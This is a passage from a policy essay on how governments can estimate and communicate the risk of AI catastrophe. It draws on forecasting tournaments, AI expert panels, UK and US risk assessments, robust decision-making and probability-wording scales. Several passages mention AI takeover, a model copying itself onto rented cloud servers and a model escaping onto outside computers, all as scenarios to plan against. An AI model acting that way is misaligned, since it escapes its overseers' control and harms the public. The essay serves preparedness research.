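The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tested whether debate would lead experts to agree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants were either specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

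The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, and the threshold for a catastrophe was around 800 million deaths, far higher than in the 2025 Delphi study. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

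Months of debate in the tournament changed few participants' minds. Those most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed mainly about what would follow from those developments, which no event during the tournament could settle.

The format may have contributed. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates, and one often waited more than a week for a reply. Commenters also pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about human extinction from AI is common. Only 9% of the superforecasters had attended one. The specialists were therefore not a representative sample of their fields.

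The wording of a question can matter even more than who is asked. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when people answered in odds ("1 in X") rather than percentages. Commenters disagreed about whether the odds format or the accompanying examples of rare events caused the drop. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, but nobody had tested this.

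### Who was right about AI progress?

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On four questions about AI performance, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

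This counts in the specialists' favour, but only slightly. The four results are closely related, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Both groups also expected much faster progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

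The most important finding for an assessor is that accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. This is a problem for applying Cooke's method to AI catastrophe. If the seed questions were about AI benchmarks, the specialists would get more weight and the estimated probability of catastrophe would rise, whereas using the whole set of 38 would make the weights roughly equal. The choice of seed questions would therefore affect the estimate, but there is no evidence that either set identifies the people who are right about catastrophe. Pooling does help with ordinary forecasts, where the group's median was considerably more accurate than a typical member's forecast.

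The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly to see who changes their mind and who turns out to be right. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast was much too low, although a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

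Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they expected scores near 90% on another programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by the end of 2025, but the best models reached only about 80%. Adding a few years' progress to every expert forecast would therefore be a crude correction.

Results also depend on which experts are asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts on FRI's panel accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A survey of one expert would miss the half that comes from disagreement. Experts' views also change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI in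 surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in one from 2023. That change may reflect real learning, or just a long-standing habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

### Language models as panellists

SaferAI used language models in place of experts for eight of its nine cyber scenarios. Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more widely, using a Delphi process made up entirely of language models. Five copies of a model took different professional roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and a sixth mediated.

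Researchers first tested panels of language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked for the missing one. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the panels' skill disappeared when the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the panels were relying on knowledge of the agents and not just on patterns in the numbers.

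The researchers then compared the panels with human experts. In one study of how AI would help criminals to write malware, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5.0. The models did worse on open-ended quantities and distant dates. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, the models' median estimate for sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm.

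The main advantage of an AI panel is that an analyst can rerun it to fix a mistake, whereas reconvening a human panel could take weeks. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware survey with AI models, the estimates of the average ransom were oddly low. The models' written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was only about victims who do pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, which largely corrected the problem.

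The main weakness of using AI models as simulated experts is that five copies of one model do not provide five independent judgements. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, estimates from the same model playing different roles differed by 2.4 points, while estimates from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models hardly changed. Most of the agreement in the final answers therefore came from asking the same model five times. The models' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

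Whether AI can match the best human forecasters is in dispute. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. But FRI last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. In a separate contest in spring 2026, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the best bots.

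Even if language models clearly matched human forecasters in these contests, that would be little evidence that they can judge long-term risk equally well. The contests use questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, and the results of FRI's tournament suggest that skill at such questions is little guide to who is right about long-term risk. Language models are most useful to an assessor for filling in the many small steps of a risk model and for finding badly worded questions before human experts see them.

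### Should anyone state a probability of catastrophe?

Some critics think that numbers for AI catastrophe do more harm than good. Two writers made this case in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They have long criticised apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement and say they have no special expertise in AI. They argue that "p(doom)", slang for someone's probability that AI will destroy humanity, looks precise and scientific but rests on assumptions that few people examine. They would rather study the actual routes to disaster, which they say usually resemble familiar dangers with familiar remedies.

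They also argue that people extrapolate too freely from alarming incidents, most of which involved models being tested with their safeguards off. They think a fixation on extinction distracts from the more obvious risk that people will misuse AI. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be catastrophic even if humanity survived.

The objection to unexamined assumptions is strong against a bare number but much weaker against an estimate that sets out each step, as a fault tree does, because readers can see and challenge the assumptions. The point about incidents is correct but limited, because today's commercial models with working safeguards provide little evidence about later models, or about models whose safeguards someone has removed. The critics accept that AI could contribute to catastrophes. A government that agrees still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and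 it can't do that sensibly without some idea of how likely such catastrophes are.

Numerical estimates are useful for more than setting the limits on risk that SaferAI wants from regulators. Murray and colleagues point out that such estimates also let officials compare AI with other dangers, and that they can be proved wrong. A prediction that AI will cause a tenfold rise in losses from cybercrime is wrong if losses stay flat, but almost any outcome could be said to fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime.

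Paul Christiano's estimate shows both the value and the limits of a personal probability. Christiano led safety work at CAISI from 2024 to 2026, still advises it, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. In lectures published with Wiblin in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real figure was much lower, because he didn't expect developers to go quite that fast, but he still called the risk exceptionally high.

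Christiano said that there is no quantitative model to produce his 50% estimate and no set of similar past events to compare it with, and that other people might say 10% or 90%. That is too weak a basis for an official to use 50% in a cost-benefit calculation. But it is still useful to know that someone who recently ran the US government's work on AI safety considers a takeover a serious possibility and thinks the speed of development greatly affects the odds.

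It would be a mistake to average Christiano's figure with the others, because they cover different outcomes. The Delphi study's 21.5% includes purely financial disasters, the tournament's 6% is for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and Christiano's even odds are for loss of control if developers rush. His nearer-term prediction, that AI will greatly speed up AI research within a year or two, is more useful to officials because they will be able to check it.

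## What can an assessor do when no single probability is defensible?

Governments have long had to plan for disasters whose likelihood nobody can measure well. The UK government does this through the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, in July 2026.

### How the UK's risk register handles AI

Officials place each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five of impact, from minor to catastrophic. Because a flood or a cyberattack can be small or enormous, they rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, and they rate this scenario as 5–25% likely and catastrophic in impact.

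According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), these likelihoods cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious acts, because such threats change faster. The two-year limit that Mengesha and colleagues describe for emerging risks therefore no longer seems to apply to accidents. The works they cite on the subject date from 2018 and 2021, and the government has since revised its method, so their likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000 a year may also be out of date.

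The need for any likelihood at all is a bigger obstacle than the floor. If the three invented experts who answered 0.1%, 1% and 20% were judging the chance of an AI disaster in the next five years, the first answer would fall in the grid's lowest band, the second on the line between the second and third bands, and the third in the fourth band. Officials could defend almost any position on the grid by choosing which expert to use. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton warned a House of Lords committee that the UK was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

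The register avoids this difficulty by not listing AI as a separate emergency. Since 2023 it has covered only "acute" risks, sudden events that may need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change or antibiotic resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks. Officials responsible for each acute risk must also consider how chronic ones could make it worse. For example, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

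Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual changes, such as a growing dependence on automated systems, but poorly suits sudden events, such as an AI agent disabling hospital computers over a weekend. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. But emergency planners who work from the national register will mostly find AI described there as something that makes other risks worse.

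### The American assessment of 2024

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the homeland security secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND carried it out. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), compares AI with five other dangers.

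| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence that eruptions happen, but an incomplete record |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

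Willis and colleagues, whose assessment also covered pandemics and climate change, gave no probability for an AI catastrophe because the likelihood depends on human decisions about safety and use, among many other factors. This was reasonable, and more useful than giving a number without evidence to support it.

Their recommendations are harder to apply to AI. They want governments to develop plans when an assessment has adequate evidence, and to adapt planning where uncertainty can't be resolved. An official could use these recommendations to justify either waiting for more evidence or starting to plan now. In a table of ways to reduce each risk, they marked emergency response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because the possible routes to disaster were too uncertain.

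The assessment does not seem to have led to a public federal plan for AI catastrophes. The review process that President Trump created in June 2026 tests new models for hacking ability, which is a different task from preparing for disasters that testing fails to prevent.

### Choosing a plan that works in many futures

Planners usually predict what will happen and then prepare for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that under deep uncertainty this leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence, because they agree on a wrong one. Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND helped to develop in the early 2000s, starts from the available options instead. Applied to AI-assisted biological attacks, it might go like this:

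1. List the options. A government could rely on developers' safeguards, require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, or restrict the release of the most capable models.
2. Test each option against many futures, often hundreds of them in a computer model. The futures might differ in how fast AI improves, how soon freely downloadable models catch up with the best commercial ones, and how many people attempt an attack.
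3. Find where each option fails. Developers' safeguards fail if downloadable models are nearly as good as commercial ones, because users can remove the safeguards. Screening fails if attackers can easily make the DNA themselves.
4. Set signposts, which are measurable signs that the current plan is about to stop working, and decide in advance what to do when they appear. One signpost might be that downloadable models are less than six months behind.

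People who disagree about the probability of an attack can still agree on the third step. A sceptic and a pessimist may both accept that safeguards are worth little once anyone can remove them. They may still disagree about how close that point is, but they can measure it.

Mengesha and colleagues mention Dutch flood defence as one example of this kind of planning. Water managers there can plan without knowing how high the sea will be in 2100, by asking how much sea-level rise each defence can withstand, what could replace it and how long the replacement would take to build. Suppose a barrier can cope with a rise of 50 cm, the sea has already risen by 30 cm, and a new barrier takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, work has to start now, but at half a centimetre a year the managers can wait another 20 years. The signpost is the rate of rise, which they can track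 with tide gauges.

AI is a harder case because a model's abilities can jump from one release to the next, while a new law or a trained team may take years. A signpost that gives six months' warning is too late for a measure that takes two years to put in place. Governments would therefore have to set some AI signposts well below the point of danger and accept more false alarms.

### A worked example

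Suppose a government has three options and considers two possible futures. The costs below are invented, are in billions of pounds, and include the policy itself and any damage from AI. An option's "regret" in each future is its cost minus the cost of the best option in that future.

| Option | Cost, mild future | Cost, severe future | Regret, mild | Regret, severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
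| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Prepare | 10 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Halt development | 40 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Preparing is never the best choice in hindsight, but it falls short of the best choice by at most 25, the smallest maximum regret of the three options. A government that wants to limit how far it could fall short should therefore prepare, and it can decide this without assigning a probability.

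A government that instead wants to minimise the average cost needs some idea of the probability. If the severe future has probability p, waiting costs 100p on average, preparing costs 10 + 20p and halting costs 40 − 35p. Preparing costs less on average than waiting when p is above 12.5%, and less than halting when p is below about 54.5%.

An assessor who cannot defend a single probability needs to give the minister a range. If preparing is justified when the probability is above 12.5%, a range of 15% to 50% is enough for the minister to choose to prepare, and there is no reason to spend another year finding out whether the true figure is 20% or 40%. With a range of 5% to 50%, more evidence might change the decision, but only if it helps show whether the probability is above or below 12.5%.

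The best option depends as much on the costs as on the probability. If preparation worked less well, so that the severe future cost 50 rather than 30 with preparation, the largest regret from preparing would rise to 45, and halting would be the option whose largest regret is smallest. Preparing would then have the lowest average cost only if the probability of the severe future were between about 17% and 40%. An assessor presenting such a table should show how much each cost can change before the best option changes.

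### What would a government need to be able to do?

Capability-based planning, which defence planners use, starts with the abilities a government would need in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues argue that response is the easier part to plan, whereas Willis and colleagues thought AI too uncertain for response planning. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, for example, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown? Planners can ask these questions without knowing how likely the scenario is.

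Their August 2026 pilot study covered four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, they varied the scenarios on three yes-or-no questions, including whether someone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. They listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model.

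For each scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The team did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each.

They found that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise in biological and cyber crises than after a loss of control or a concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government with most of the necessary capabilities might still be unable to respond.

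Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy the researchers tried. They suggest that a government could start work before it has settled how much risk to accept. This deserves some caution because the strategies all draw on the same few ratings and would tend to agree anyway. "Mobilise institutions" is also so broad that it helps a little in almost any crisis. When the researchers counted only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%.

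Mengesha and colleagues rightly describe their rankings as tentative. The study is more useful for showing that a small team can list specific powers for ministers to check. The UK already runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered all 23 of its emergency response capabilities, but no department is clearly responsible for working out which of them an AI crisis would require.

In June 2026, the British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues think it does not work out what the state would have to do in each. In a first check, each of their own crisis scenarios could occur in at least two of the five worlds. Most fitted "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn", however, so a government that expects slow progress would have reason to discount their results.

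### Deciding on the response in advance

Capability-based planning sets out what abilities a government should hold, but not when to use them. An "if-then commitment" does this by specifying a danger sign and the action that must follow it. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the developer withholds it until specified safeguards work. The assessor has to detect whether a model has this ability, but nobody has to predict when one will.

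Leading AI companies have voluntarily adopted commitments of this kind. Mengesha credits them with clear triggers and named decision-makers, but notes that each company mostly looks at its own models and treats each danger separately. Their policies include no clear response to a cyberattack that disables safety systems at a biological laboratory, or to a model that escapes onto outside computers but can't improve itself. Competition also weakens these commitments. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for example, makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do.

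Governments can make such commitments too. Xavier suggests that public bodies set triggers for independent review, tighter access or suspension of an AI system. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their plans for a common set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and clashes, such as two agencies that each expect the other to order a shutdown. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond.

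The plans would show how others intend to respond, which may matter as much as the trigger. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players pay into a shared fund to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapses when players don't know where the danger threshold lies, even if they understand the stakes and want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. AI companies have a similar reason to carry on if they don't know how dangerous a model must be before their rivals will pause.

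Whoever sets an advance threshold still faces the trade-off between misses and false alarms, and repeated false alarms would put officials under pressure to relax it. A threshold also gives no protection against a disaster that the people who set it failed to imagine.

### Dangers that nobody has imagined yet

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for such dangers. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on past losses covers only the first group. The aim is to move as many as possible from the third group into the second.

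One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might have stopped them. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the teams would then repeat the process.

The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the amount of caesium, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. These details let each insurer look up which buildings and workers it covered in the affected area.

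Suppose a known type of AI-assisted fraud happens twice a year and costs $10m each time, for an expected loss of $20m a year. The writers then describe a new kind of attack on payment systems, which the underwriters estimate has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year and would cost $10bn. This adds $50m to the expected annual loss, so an estimate based only on history would have missed more than two-thirds of the total.

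Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to stay independent. This is wise, because people who have spent weeks making a story vivid are likely to overestimate its chances. Vivid detail can mislead the underwriters too. A bomb in Atlanta on a particular Tuesday is far less likely than a bomb in some American city this decade, yet it may seem more likely because it is easier to picture. The underwriters should therefore estimate the probability of the whole class of attack that the story represents.

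The case for the proposal rests on a mathematical model, not a trial with real teams. The proposal also depends on the underwriters' probabilities, and the underwriters would have no better evidence about AI than the experts whose estimates disagree widely. Its main benefit is a longer list of dangers, which could supply new scenarios for robust decision-making or new triggers for if-then commitments.

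### Do the probabilities come back by another route?

Critics can object that methods like these only hide the probabilities. Someone has to choose the futures, and if each counts equally, that choice determines the result. American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the mid-2000s, and 12 involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities based on them was bound to favour counter-terrorism. The full set in the August 2026 pilot has 28 scenarios, and weighting them equally gives each about 3.6%, whether it is fairly plausible or barely possible.

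Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library acts as the weighting. They respond by declaring in advance how the scenarios will vary, so that others can see the bias and redo the analysis with a different set. Disclosing the bias is better than hiding it, but does not remove it. A government could go further by asking a group of sceptics to draw up a second set of scenarios and checking which conclusions hold for both sets.

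Another objection to the regret rule is that a single extreme scenario can determine the policy, so anyone who can get a sufficiently terrible one onto the list can decide what the government does. Suppose the cost of the severe future in the worked example rises to 10,000 if the government waits and 3,000 if it prepares, but stays at 5 if it halts. The largest regret is then 2,995 for preparing now and 40 for halting. A government that follows the rule will halt AI development even if the chance of the severe future is one in a million, when waiting would cost 0.01 on average and halting would cost 40.

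A defender can reply that nobody has to use the regret rule alone. In this version, halting has the lowest average cost if the chance of the severe future is above about 1%, preparing if it is between about 0.14% and 1%, and waiting if it is below about 0.14%. The assessor still doesn't need an exact probability, but she needs to say whether it is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million. This limits planning without probabilities, which works best when the options differ moderately in cost and worst for the extreme outcomes that most worry people about AI.

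A list of 65 desirable capabilities is little help to a finance ministry that can pay for only six and must choose among them. Supporters of robust planning would prioritize measures that help in many futures and cheap protection against the worst ones. Mengesha and colleagues would have governments start by naming a lead agency for each type of AI crisis and checking that it has working contacts with developers and allied regulators. Both steps cost little and would help in many kinds of emergency.

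Expensive measures are harder to justify in this way. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their ratings can be used to rank capabilities but not to divide up a budget. Building the ability to shut down a deployed model across several cloud companies would require new laws, technical work and regular exercises, and the money could otherwise go to flood defences or hospitals. Before funding it, a finance minister would reasonably ask how likely the country is to need that ability, and the assessor would have to give at least a rough range of probabilities.

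## How should uncertain findings be put to those who decide?

Even a well-founded range of probabilities is of little use to a minister who misunderstands it. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other members of the board what odds they had meant when they approved the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

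In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, reviewed a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman (2019) explains in *War and Chance* that the officer who wrote the report meant the phrase as a warning and later put the odds at about three in ten. The defence secretary also read it as a warning, but the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked. President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan, and after the invasion collapsed at the Bay of Pigs that April, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

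The chiefs had given Kennedy a reason for doubt. They rated the landing itself favourably, but wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Suppose they had put the chance of a successful landing at 80%, and the chance of an uprising or reinforcements after it at 40%. The chance of both would then have been 32%, and Kennedy would have been very unlikely to read that as an endorsement.

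### Three official scales

Kent's remedy was a chart tying a few phrases to numbers. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take six. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban "serious possibility". Some colleagues laughed at the chart, and it never became compulsory, but official bodies now use similar scales.

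| UK intelligence | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: up to 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
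| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The British "probability yardstick" is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The third scale, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, is in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

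The scales used to express probability in words conflict. A 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" to a British analyst, "unlikely" to an American one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. UK AISI and CAISI have already published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, and if they used "unlikely" in a joint judgement, they would have to specify whose scale they were following.

The scales are least precise at low probabilities, which is a more serious problem for catastrophic risk. A British analyst would describe both a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance as "remote". In the planning example with the extreme scenario, a government's best option changed at about 1% and again at about 0.14%, but neither intelligence scale distinguishes between these probabilities. For very severe outcomes, an assessor should therefore accompany the verbal term with at least the probability's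 order of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100".

### Likelihood and confidence

Two findings can have the same probability but deserve very different amounts of trust. An estimated 10% chance that a model completes a simulated attack may be based on a thousand test runs, while the same estimate that a criminal group will try that attack this year may be the middle of a wide range of guesses. A minister might act on the first figure but ask for more intelligence before relying on the second.

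IPCC authors express this difference with a separate confidence rating, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence and high agreement together justify high confidence. There is no formula for combining the two, so two teams might rate the same material differently, but each has to write a "traceable account" of its reasons that others can check.

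Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. "Low confidence that AI will cause a disaster" sounds like "AI probably won't cause a disaster", when it may only mean that the evidence is poor. They also say that "about as likely as not", which expresses a likelihood, should never be used to mean "we don't know".

They also set out when to give no probability. If authors know the direction of an effect but not its size, they should state a confidence level if they can. If they can give a range, they may be able to attach a likelihood to it. If the process is poorly understood, they should assign neither confidence nor likelihood, and instead describe the evidence, the level of agreement and what the outcome depends on. Much of the evidence on loss of control over AI would fall into this group.

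British intelligence analysts use three confidence levels, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last of these matters for AI, because even a well-run test of today's models deserves less confidence as a guide to next year's. The analysts also state what would increase their confidence.

ODNI bans American analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but this has not ended the confusion. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government college, found that agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant, 17 years after the flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons had used them without a definition. It also pointed out that the two ratings can't be fully independent. For example, an analyst can't sensibly say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another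 and that she has low confidence in this judgement, because weak evidence could not have made her almost certain.

### Do readers understand the scales?

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's probability terms on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For every sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had meant, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the wording. One group saw only the words, and a second could open the IPCC's conversion table at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

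Among people who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the intended 90–100%. With the table available, 6% did. This test is strict, since an answer of 85–100% counts as only partly right. But for "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range entirely outside the official one of below 10%. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than intended, which made strong findings seem weaker and remote risks seem more likely.

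Some of the sentences contained double negatives, which may have confused people but probably don't explain much of the result, because answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term. Even for "very likely", where the sentences were straightforward, about three in ten people gave a range entirely outside the official one.

Budescu, Por and colleagues later repeated their earlier work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning, rising to 40% when people also saw the numerical probabilities. Adding the numbers is worthwhile because it takes only a few characters, though most answers were still wrong. The participants were members of the public, whereas a minister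 can ask her advisers what they mean. Expertise still doesn't guarantee a shared meaning, since the professionals on Kent's board had drafted their sentence together and understood it differently.

In advice for an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication, Budescu suggested letting authors give a narrower range than the standard one, such as "likely (65–75%)", when the evidence supports it. Assessors of AI risk could do the same.

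### The L'Aquila earthquake

A finding can also change on its way to the public. In early 2009, months of small tremors had frightened people in L'Aquila, an Italian city with a history of destructive earthquakes. On 31 March the national Civil Protection Department brought scientists from its major-risks commission to the city. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi thought a repeat of the great 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term but said nobody could rule it out.

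The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a very different message in a television interview that day. He said that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed with the interviewer that people should relax with a glass of wine. He had recorded the interview before the scientists met. In a phone call that investigators recorded the day before, the head of the department had called the meeting a media operation to calm the public.

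Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the victims had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance, instead of going outside after a tremor as local families usually did. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had argued that the seven assessed the risk superficially and wrongly reassured people, though many headlines presented the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that result a year later.

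The department used one meeting both to assess the danger and to calm people down. As a result, residents mistook an official's message for a scientific finding, and the scientists then had to answer for it in court. The word "unlikely" would not have helped residents much either. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a major earthquake that week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An earthquake would have remained very unlikely, but a hundredfold increase might persuade a family in an old stone house to sleep elsewhere for a few nights. The government could still reasonably have decided not to evacuate the city.

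An assessor can avoid this confusion by publishing its finding in its own words and leaving ministers to announce their response separately. In December 2026, when the White House repeated "the government's assessment" of AI discoveries in cryptography, outsiders had no published text from the assessor to compare with the official message.

### Rewriting a finding about AI

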